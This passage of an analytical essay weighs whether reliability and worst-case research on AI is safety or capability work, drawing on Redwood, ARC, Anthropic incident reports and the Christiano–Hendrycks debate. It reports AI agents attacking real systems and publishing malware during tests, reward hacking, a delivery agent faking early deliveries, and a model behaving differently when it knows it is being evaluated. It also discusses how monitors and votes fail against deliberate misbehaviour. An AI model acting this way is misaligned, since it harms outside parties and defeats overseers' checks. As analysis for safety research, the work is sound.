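The attacks became twice as hard, but the failure rate on ordinary text did not visibly change. The random sample was too small to show whether it had. Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 new snippets at least twice each, and only 2,447 of them contained injuries. Two misses out of 2,447 are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the miss rate, the team would have needed roughly 60,000 snippets with injuries, or about 2.5 million snippets in total. They therefore also measured how long people took to find a failure, which an ordinary accuracy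 test does not measure.

Writing for the Redwood team four months later, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, regretted the positive tone of the original announcement. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate, and blatant failures remained. A colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%. Much of the apparent gain may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. The contractors had also written mostly borderline cases, because Redwood had asked them to include an injury while pushing the classifier's score as low as possible, which gave them no reason to make the injuries severe.

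The reassessment also bears on how to classify research, because Redwood's method was about as focused on the worst case as a method can be, yet ordinary progress might have removed many of the failures it found. dmz calls an accidental miss "a capability failure, not an intent alignment failure", because a model that was trying its best could still fail to understand that a sentence described an injury. A much larger model would probably have improved the results without teaching the team much about alignment. A commenter found that GPT-3 classified the exploding-eyes example correctly when told to work through the text step by step. Another member of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, since the example was built to fool a different model, and that the important question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 itself.

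Redwood did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because it had identified several mistakes in how it ran the project. It recommended training on the most blatant failures, updating the classifier far more often, and choosing tasks in which only a competent model could cause a catastrophe. It then moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check.

Later research has tried to depend less on finding particular examples. Latent adversarial training disturbs a network's internal activity during training instead of searching for a text that would trigger the failure. Wu and Hilton treat adversarial training as a special case of ARC's plan to reduce an estimated probability of failure. In principle, that plan would also cover failures that no attacker has found. In ARC's current version, one process searches for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe,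 another trains the model to avoid it, and a separate AI system judges which outputs are catastrophic. ARC sees two main obstacles. A model smarter than the judge could fool it, and nobody can yet estimate the rate of rare catastrophes fast enough to use it in training.

### The same methods in ordinary products

Most of these techniques came from outside AI safety, and many have everyday uses. Yang and colleagues trace rare-event estimation to fields such as finance and manufacturing, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) uses methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. Angell and colleagues apply the same procedure to harmful answers as to hallucination and flattery, which are ordinary product-quality problems.

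Adversarial testing is just as widespread. Software engineers feed programs malformed input to make them crash. Ziegler and colleagues cite several earlier projects in which people wrote examples to fool language models, and most of these were about general language understanding rather than preventing catastrophes. They also note that most earlier experimental work on alignment aimed for good average performance in settings where no single action could be disastrous. Classifying by method would therefore count some routine product testing as safety research and exclude much of what alignment researchers did.

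Whether a project needs special methods depends on how rare the failure is and how many runs the tester can do, not on how much harm the failure causes. A catastrophe that happens once in 100 runs will show up in any reasonably large test, while a formatting error that happens once in 10 million runs requires a method such as importance sampling. As computing gets cheaper, testers can do more runs, so a failure that was too rare to find by ordinary sampling one year may not need special methods the next.

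Ngo is right that work on very rare failures looks different, at least in how researchers measure them. But importance sampling in a project's plan shows only that the failure is rare, and the proposal also requires it to be catastrophic. To classify the study of secret tokens, someone would still have to judge how much harm a leaked secret can do.

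## Is a rare mistake the same problem as rare deliberate misbehaviour?

Suppose two coding agents each destroy a customer's records once in 100,000 jobs. The first sometimes confuses two folders with similar names. The second deletes records that show it broke a rule, if nobody seems to be watching. The agents have the same failure rate and worst-case loss, but clearer folder names would help only with the first, while closer monitoring would help more with the second.

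Misbehaviour is "deliberate" here if it depends on whether breaking a rule serves some goal and whether the system expects anyone to notice. The system need not be conscious. Ngo's worst case in *Defining alignment research* is mainly of this kind, since he has in mind misbehaviour that occurs mostly when a model expects to escape detection. The objection that reliability is a capability is mainly about mistakes, such as those that make a taxi crash on 1% of its trips. So the two sides are partly talking about different failures.

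### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose an agent makes random mistakes on 1% of its jobs. Its operator has it attempt each job three times, independently, and goes with the majority. The result is wrong only if at least two attempts fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The failure rate drops from 1% to about 0.03%. With five attempts it drops to about 0.001%, so the operator makes failures about a thousand times rarer without improving the agent.

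Now suppose the agent misbehaves whenever a job gives it access to payment details, which happens in 1% of jobs. All three attempts at such a job meet the same trigger and misbehave, so the vote still fails 1% of the time, and even a hundred attempts wouldn't help. If the trigger causes only a tenth of the agent's failures and the rest are random, a vote of three fails about 0.12% of the time, and more attempts can't bring that below 0.1%.

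Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same science question. The random part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the part that repeats from run to run didn't change. They add that averaging is impractical for agents that act in the world, because the operator usually can't undo one attempt before the next. For example, an agent can't unsend an email to try a different version.

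Voting among copies of a model separates random failures from systematic ones, which isn't quite the same as separating mistakes from misbehaviour. If a customer writes 03/04 for 3 April and every copy reads it as 4 March, the vote gives the wrong date, though the model has no bad aim. But a tester who includes that date will see the error every time, and stating the date format fixes it. Deliberate misbehaviour may not appear in a test that offers no opportunity for it, and if the operator blocks one route, the system has a reason to look for another.

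Separate runs can also affect one another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in the summer of 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. The overall rate of 8% therefore combines 21% for Mythos 5 with about 1% for all the other models. Anyone who treated the runs as independent would also underestimate the chance of several going wrong together.

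### Failures where the stakes are highest

Two hypothetical agents, F and G, each do a million jobs, of which 1,000 involve critical systems. A failure does 100,000 units of damage on a critical job and 1 unit on any other. Agent F fails at random on 1 job in 10,000. Agent G fails on a tenth of the critical jobs and never on the rest.

| | Agent F | Agent G |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 100 | 100 |
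| Nines of reliability | 4 | 4 |
| Expected failures on critical jobs | 0.1 | 100 |
| Mean cost per job | 0.01 | 10 |

G does a thousand times as much damage as F with the same success rate. The general relationship is

mean harm = failure rate × mean stakes + covariance of failure and stakes

where the stakes are what a failure would cost on a given job, and the covariance is positive if failures tend to happen where the stakes are high. For F the covariance is zero. For G it accounts for almost all of the harm, and a count of nines leaves it out.

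Mistakes can cluster in the same way, because emergencies are unusual and unusual situations are hard. But a system that misbehaves to gain an advantage has a reason to wait until the advantage is large, so we should expect the covariance to be positive when misbehaviour is deliberate.

A test can estimate the covariance only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, analysis of the model's internal states linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether the audit's failure rate is too low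 or too high.

### Shlegeris's reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research separates several reasons for assuming that things will go as badly as they could. He thinks people often confuse them, and that each calls for a different answer when someone says that a scenario is far-fetched. Most of them apply to mistakes as well as to adversaries:

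| Reason to assume the worst | Mistakes | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Something is working against you | No | Yes |
| Most of the possible results are bad | Yes | Only for the chance that training produces one |
| A solution should hold under any conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Effort does more good in worse scenarios | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Many unlikely problems add up | Yes | Yes |
| People are too optimistic about plans | Yes | Yes |

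To illustrate the first reason, Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps. He expects the AI to find a trap they miss. If one action in a billion is disastrous, an agent that errs at random will almost never take it, but an agent searching for such an action may well find it. The search selects for strange actions, so an action's strangeness is no reason to dismiss it. A sceptic has to show that nothing is searching, or that disastrous actions don't exist or are too hard to find.

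The second reason is that the training process may produce a dangerous model by chance. Shlegeris says that if half of the models it could produce were aligned, the chance of survival would be 50%, so the right response to a sceptic is to argue about what the possible models look like. Even research on deliberate misbehaviour therefore includes the question of how often training would produce a dangerous model.

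Cryptographers want a general solution, so they assume that someone reads every message. Shlegeris would drop such an assumption only if it made the problem impossible.

The fourth reason is about where effort makes the most difference. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, p, follows a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − progress))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability of success, p, is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. A little progress therefore helps about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. This means optimists should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, and pessimists should work on scenarios that are better than they expect.

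The fifth reason, which Shlegeris calls "Murphyjitsu", is that a good outcome may require a hundred separate things to go right. He gives the example of a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI's training data. If 100 such problems each have an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%. The sixth reason, suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, is that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

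Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris quotes, reduces the list to two questions, when one should believe that things will go badly and when one should work on cases where they do. Only the first of the six reasons requires an opponent. A bridge designer could give the other five, since most ways of assembling steel also fail to produce a bridge that can carry traffic. If Ngo's worst-case research differs from careful engineering in kind, and not just in the amount of care, the difference depends mostly on that first reason.

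### How reliability can increase danger

In the impact statement of their study of agents, Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent can be reliable, in the sense of being consistent, robust and well calibrated, while its goals conflict with what the user intended. Suppose a delivery company tells an agent to reduce late parcels, and the agent marks every parcel as delivered an hour early. It does this however the manager words the request, and it correctly predicts that the number of parcels recorded as late will fall. Making the agent more reliable in this sense wouldn't help the customers. Rabanser and colleagues also worry that companies could use good reliability scores to justify releasing a system too soon.

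Hägele and colleagues expect mistakes to be the larger problem. They trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to pursue it steadily, which suggests that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a bad goal. But the training target was correct by design, and Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers specify the wrong target, the resulting errors could dominate as other errors shrink.

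Reliability can also help a system carry out a harmful plan, because a long plan depends on many steps going right. Suppose an agent does 10 million jobs of 500 steps each, and one in a million faulty steps causes a catastrophe. In 1 job in 10,000, the agent instead begins a harmful 500-step plan, and any faulty step exposes it.

| Success per step | Accidental catastrophes | Deliberate catastrophes | Total |
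|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| 99.9% | 5 | 606 | 611 |
| 99.99% | 0.5 | 951 | 952 |

The first extra nine prevents 45 accidents and lets about 600 more harmful plans succeed. The same nine would make the agent safer overall if it began such plans in fewer than about 1 in 130,000 jobs. Research that made the agent follow rules more reliably could also reduce the number of plans it begins. But research that only makes the agent better at completing whatever it starts isn't clearly safety research, even though it removes rare failures.

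Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on this kind of incompetence for part of its safety argument. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Making models dependable at long tasks could weaken that argument even if the models' aims stayed the same.

More reliable systems also get riskier work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos Preview is both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice because skilled guides lead harder climbs. In its risk assessment, Anthropic adds that people use the model more autonomously than earlier ones and that it is better at working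 around restrictions.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the failure rate on a test of destructive actions fell from 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview, a factor of about 31. Total harm would be the same for both models if users gave the newer one about 31 times as many chances to do damage, or if each of its failures did about 31 times as much harm.

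### An incident that fits neither type

A fair objection is that real failures often fall between the two types. A model may chase a high score, or break a rule carelessly to finish a task, without plotting against anyone. Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests produced a well-documented example. Its models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. In seven runs, models attacked real systems. In the run that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed.

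Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treats the cases then known as something close to a mistake. It describes them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and saw biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

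An honest mistake should disappear when the model gets the information it lacked. Anthropic checked this by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which fits a misunderstanding of its instructions. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. Only unambiguous proof made it stop. That is hard to call a simple mistake, but Mythos 5 also didn't try to hide what it had done, and one would expect a system with a secret plan to do so.

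A majority vote across runs would have given little protection in these cases. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. A third model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it carried on in most reruns, so a majority vote would have chosen the attack.

The averages would have been misleading too. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad as the seven harmful runs, which puts the rate at about 1 in 69 million. But in a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That figure probably exaggerates the danger, since an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. Still, neither the average over all transcripts nor the tests before release indicated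 such a high rate. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 behaved better in those tests than most earlier Claude models.

The objection is right that the labels can fail, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. Voting fails when runs go wrong together, an average misleads when failures concentrate in dangerous situations, and tests mislead when behaviour changes under observation. The incidents clearly had the first two features but showed only slight signs of the third. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Careless rule-breaking can therefore call for worst-case research even if nobody would call it deliberate.

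Deliberate misbehaviour may also begin with reward hacking, an ordinary flaw in training where a model earns a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to do this, then gave it a simulated task that it couldn't complete honestly. The retrained model attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did so. Fixing the training tasks that reward such shortcuts would improve the model's everyday work and reduce the risk of an attack, so Ngo's criterion doesn't settle whether this is safety or capability research.

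Anthropic also had to choose between two versions of Mythos 5. One had trained on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting that it couldn't succeed. The other had skipped these tasks and been penalised for asking needless questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a model trained on more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Ngo says developers are under pressure to trade worst-case for average-case performance. Anthropic's choice resembles that trade, and its tests were too imprecise to show what it was giving up.

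## Which other tests could separate safety from capability research?

When Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5, it compared their usability as well as their alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to make a similar comparison for every new safety method, and to show that the method improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Under this test, it doesn't matter whether the method prevents rare or common failures.

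### Measured side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the test with three models, which are unrelated to the Models A, B and C of earlier examples. A researcher wants to raise model A's score on some safety metric. Model B scores higher than A on that metric and has the same general capabilities. Model C also scores higher, but the researcher has made it more intelligent too, and Hendrycks and Mazeika call this extra intelligence a capabilities externality. Since intelligence can help or harm safety, C may not be safer overall despite its higher score, so B is a clearer improvement.

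Capability research can have safety benefits too. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general data, makes models more accurate and more robust. Conversely, training on users' preferences tends to make models smarter, because users prefer smart models. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest picking out the part of a safety goal that doesn't depend on general ability. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Raising accuracy is capability research, so they recommend working on calibration and honesty. Similarly, researchers could teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of users' preferences about summaries and code.

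The test measures a method's effect on both a safety metric and a measure of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model has learned from. More accurate image models usually detect anomalies better, so a method that raises both scores may improve detection no more than the gain in accuracy would predict. Other methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

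A simple formula compares a method with the trend:

gain beyond the trend = change in safety score − slope × change in accuracy

Suppose detection normally improves by half a point for each point of accuracy. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 of detection only matches this trend, while one that adds 2 points of detection and no accuracy beats it by 2. A third method, which adds 4 points of accuracy and 5 of detection, beats the trend by 3, but it has the same side effect as the first, a 4-point rise in accuracy.

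Hendrycks and Mazeika offer two standards, and the third method meets only one of them. The weaker standard asks researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, loosely called a safety-capabilities ratio. The stricter one asks them not to raise general capabilities at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer the stricter standard for anyone who wants to be cautious. They answer the objection that some safety problems appear only in more capable models by arguing that many neglected problems don't need such models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build them.

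Measuring side effects partly avoids Ngo's complaint that the effects of research are hard to foresee. A researcher can measure how a method affects accuracy today, but not what other people will build on it. A study of a network's internal workings might not change any benchmark score when it is published, but still lead to a better network design five years later.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

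Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, applied the same idea to the benchmarks that safety researchers use. The term means passing off capability improvements as progress on safety, which is easy if a larger model automatically gets a better safety score.

The group first needed a single number for general capability. It took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and converted each score to z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that benchmark. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model:

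capability score of a model = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The squares of the weights w add up to 1. The weighted score, a single number for each model, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results. It ranged from about −7.6 for a very small Qwen 1.5 model to about 4.9 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model of the time.

Next, the group ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with Spearman's correlation:

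correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and the formula assumes no ties. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A safety benchmark with a similar figure is therefore about as close to general capability as one capability benchmark is to another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. In these results, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

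| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Very hard science questions, used in research on oversight (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
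| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. The last two rows show larger models doing worse, so more capability doesn't make a model safer in every respect. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that scaling alone won't solve. These figures all describe models that are now several generations old.

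Calibration shows how much depends on the choice of metric. The Brier score, which the Princeton group later used for its agents, had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy of language models. Another measure, root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score adds two terms together:

Brier error = average of (accuracy at a given confidence − that confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

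Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95%. Their Brier errors still differ, at 0.21 and 0.0475, because the second term rewards accuracy.

### Worst cases that became ordinary questions

*Safetywashing* also discusses the dispute over worst-case research. Its list of arguments for studying adversarial robustness includes the claim that such work concerns "corner case" rather than average performance. Its list of arguments against includes the claim that driverless cars aren't in wide use because they aren't robust enough, so making them robust would increase their capabilities. These claims are close to Ngo's first criterion and the threshold argument, respectively. Ren and colleagues call both lists dubious and turn to the measurements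 instead.

Whether worst-case performance rises with capability depends on the benchmark. ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool older language models, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. Image models showed the same split. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy. Resistance to an algorithm that searches for the most damaging small change to each picture had a correlation of −0.42.

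This is probably because ANLI and ImageNet-A are fixed collections of worst cases for models from a certain period, and they may be no harder for newer models than other difficult examples. The search algorithm looks for the worst case of whichever model it is attacking, so greater knowledge alone doesn't protect a better model. A member of Redwood made much the same point about the exploding-eyes sentence. A worst-case focus therefore separates safety research from general progress better when the attack adapts to the model.

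### Objections to using correlations

A benchmark's correlation with capability across models doesn't show what a particular project did. Suppose a team adds a filter that stops a model from repeating misconceptions and leaves its other abilities unchanged. The team's work would not have improved general capabilities, but TruthfulQA would still correlate highly with capability across other models. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can fairly compare calibration methods on a single model. They still want benchmarks with low correlations because they expect researchers under pressure to ignore any rule that methods be compared on the same model.

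A high correlation may also mean that the benchmark measures the danger poorly. MT-Bench tests whether people would like a chatbot's answers to 80 sets of questions, so its scores are weak evidence of what the chatbot would do once in 10 million conversations. Ren and colleagues say that if dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. In that case the field needs a better benchmark, and the correlation is no reason to reclassify research on those edge cases as capability work. A low correlation also proves little, since a benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

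With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The uncertainty is even greater because many of the models belong to the same few families. Rankings also ignore the size of differences. If safety scores rose only from 50.1 to 50.9, but rose with every increase in capability, the correlation would be 1 even though the improvement would hardly matter.

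Finally, the companies that train the largest models may also do the most safety training, which would make capability and safety scores rise together without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues found similar but somewhat weaker patterns in base models, which haven't yet had chat training. Their correlation with capability was 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.64 for MT-Bench, so extra safety training probably isn't the main explanation for those two benchmarks.

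### Christiano and Hendrycks on useful safety work

In January 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that capability and alignment research were "almost the same thing", because progress in deep learning had also made systems safer. The forum post *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* led to a debate in its comments between Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks.

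Christiano agreed with Altman that smarter systems make fewer dangerous mistakes, such as starting a war by misreading a strategic situation, but he thought such mistakes were a small part of the potential harm. He worried more about systems that try to cause harm. For those, he thought their safety at a given level of capability mattered, and reaching that level sooner wouldn't help. He also agreed that much safety research makes AI more useful, such as work on robustness and RLHF. Some people in the safety community wanted to avoid such work for that reason, but Christiano thought this would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

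Hendrycks answered that plenty of safety research doesn't raise general accuracy, including most work on adversarial robustness, transparency, anomaly detection and honesty. He ultimately wanted a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but he didn't trust researchers to pursue it case by case. They face uncertainty, competition and large rewards for making models more capable, and can easily persuade themselves that a capability gain will help safety later. He therefore wanted an explicit goal of measurably avoiding capabilities externalities. As a warning, he cited InstructGPT, a model that an alignment team at OpenAI trained on human feedback. He said this work had brought ChatGPT forward considerably, which made Google more competitive and drew billions of dollars into AI.

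Christiano replied that unreliability is a major obstacle to many uses of machine learning, so any robustness work that helps real systems will make products more valuable. He disagreed even more strongly about honesty, because confident falsehoods were keeping companies such as Google from releasing AI products. He also thought people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, a definition he found too vague to support a rule.

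Hendrycks used "general capabilities" to mean abilities that help with a very wide range of tasks, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency. He did not equate them with commercial value. In computer vision, he would measure them by ImageNet accuracy, which adversarial robustness research tends to lower. If robustness became the best way to raise accuracy, capability researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move on. He distinguished honesty, which is reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which also requires accurate beliefs. He couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy came from interpretability research.

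This answers part of the threshold argument. Engineers who stop a taxi from crashing may make it fit to sell without improving its reasoning or planning. But the money from selling taxis can pay for more capable AI. Hendrycks accepted that safety work could speed up development this way, though he thought the effect was very small compared with that of direct capability work.

Christiano wanted to weigh the two effects instead of using a ratio or a prohibition:

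value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI timelines

Christiano compared a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities with one that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The first has an infinite ratio of safety to capabilities and complies with a rule against side effects. If each unit of capabilities brings one unit of acceleration, and X units of safety progress would make up for that acceleration, the second project is better whenever X is below 9. Christiano preferred the second, and complained that he had seen no reasonable calculation in favour of the emphasis on side effects.

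He roughly guessed that if 10% of researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought the same number of extra people working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress also depends on computing power. At 1% faster, ten years of progress would take about nine years and eleven months.

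Another participant objected that safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas, and pointed to Christiano's own early work on human feedback. Christiano thought clever ideas had mattered less than spending money on larger models. He attributed any acceleration of AI by people concerned about safety mostly to OpenAI's training of GPT-3, a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities. He blamed the excitement over ChatGPT on how OpenAI released it, since Anthropic had trained a similar assistant earlier without publicising it.

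Christiano and Hendrycks could both be right, because Christiano's 1% is an average over all safety research and InstructGPT may have been a rare project with a very large effect. A few such projects might account for most of the acceleration, so a forecast based on the typical safety project would miss it, much as average performance can hide a catastrophe. In that case, it makes sense to examine only the projects most likely to have large side effects.

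The harm from acceleration is also hard to estimate. In a related discussion, Christiano described an advance that makes AI look a year more impressive now but brings dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because investment and chip production can't speed up as much. The world loses a year now but gets half a year back later, and the two cancel out if time shortly before dangerous systems arrive is twice as useful for safety research as time now. He still thought faster progress was probably harmful on balance.

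### Researchers' goals

A commenter on *Defining alignment research* proposed a simpler test. Research counts as alignment research if it primarily aims to make AIs aligned, and as capability research if it primarily aims to make them more capable. The commenter cared most about getting people to switch from asking how to build AGI to asking whether their colleagues' AGI would be aligned.

Ngo answered with two cases that the test handles badly. Someone who just wants to understand how neural networks work has neither goal, though many alignment researchers value such work. The test would also count training a state-of-the-art model as alignment research if the person did it to study the model's alignment. Ngo thought people should judge the research itself, because many scientific breakthroughs came from people whom the establishment disliked. A test based on motives would favour members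 of the in-group, and readers couldn't classify a stranger's paper without first finding out about the author.

The commenter replied that motives are often easier to judge than long-term effects, since people usually know their own motives and state them. The two were partly answering different questions, because the commenter was advising researchers while Ngo was worried about who gets grants, jobs and invitations to workshops. The commenter agreed that grantmakers should look at whether a proposal seems useful for alignment, regardless of the applicant's intentions. Ngo would rather an interpretability team hired somebody fascinated by neural networks than somebody who cared deeply about AI going well but found networks dull. Another commenter preferred the second candidate, arguing that people who want their work to be useful tend to choose more useful problems.

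Ren and colleagues give some support to Ngo's worry about in-groups. They say that work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers is often labeled safety by default, even when it closely resembles an ordinary capability paper. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, raised a similar issue about Redwood's injury classifier. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere had already collected examples that fool language models, in datasets such as ANLI, and he asked whether they had been doing alignment research too. A test based on motives could class Redwood's project as alignment research and Meta's as something else, even if their methods were similar. Hendrycks also hadn't seen evidence that the capabilities externalities of this kind of work are limited.

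Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition avoids some of these problems because it is based on a project's aim. A plan to reduce harm from AI can count as safety research even if the researcher is mainly curious or needs the salary. But the definition doesn't resolve Ngo's second case, since a team could sincerely describe training the world's most capable model as a safety project.

A focus on worst-case performance is only one criterion for judging the research itself. The reviewer of Ngo's essay who proposed "robust" and "fragile" also asks whether the work explains an underlying mechanism. A finding that changing a certain setting improves performance concerns a model's internals but explains very little. The reviewer would also ask whether the work makes precise statements, and whether it helps us understand people as well as AI, since people are often confused about what they want an AI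 to do.

### Five projects compared

The table applies the main tests to five kinds of research. The second column uses the short version of Ngo's proposal, and the fourth uses Christiano's weighing of safety progress against faster timelines. The last column gives an example for each project, because the answer depends on the team.

| Project | Worst-case focus | Measured side effects | Safety against timelines | Researchers' goals |
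|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Capability, if the score averages over all answers | Safety by RMS error, capability by Brier score | Probably worthwhile | Neither, for a team that wants better weather forecasts |
| Adversarial robustness | Safety, if the failures are catastrophic | Safety for attacks that adapt, capability for old fixed sets | Worthwhile, according to Christiano | Safety, for Redwood |
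| Learning from human feedback | Mostly capability | Capability | Christiano in favour, Hendrycks against | Capability, for a company that wants a smarter chatbot |
| Agent consistency | Mixed | Unclear | Depends on the agent's aims | Neither, for a team that wants to understand how agents fail |
| Rare-failure forecasting | Safety, if the failures are catastrophic | Probably safety | Probably worthwhile | Safety, for ARC |

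Ren and colleagues didn't test agent consistency or rare-failure forecasting, so the entries for side effects in those rows are judgements. For consistency, the nearest evidence is Princeton's comparison of agents, in which the most accurate ones were only slightly more consistent than the least accurate. That suggests consistency is partly separate from general capability. It doesn't show whether a method that made an agent more consistent would also make it more accurate, which would require measuring both before and after using the method. The benefits and harms of consistency are also hard to weigh, because a consistent agent has fewer accidents but is better at completing a harmful plan.

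A forecast of rare failures doesn't change the model, so its immediate side effects are close to zero. They could grow once developers train models against the forecasts, as ARC hopes to do. A software company could use the same technique to remove a bug that spoils one program in a million.

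## Which AI company policies depend on the distinction?

A company that promises to slow its capability research has to decide which projects count. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule that depends on what a project is for, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits that would depend partly on how well a model predicts text. Neither uses Ngo's test, and reliability research is hard to classify under either.

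### Anthropic's 14-day wait

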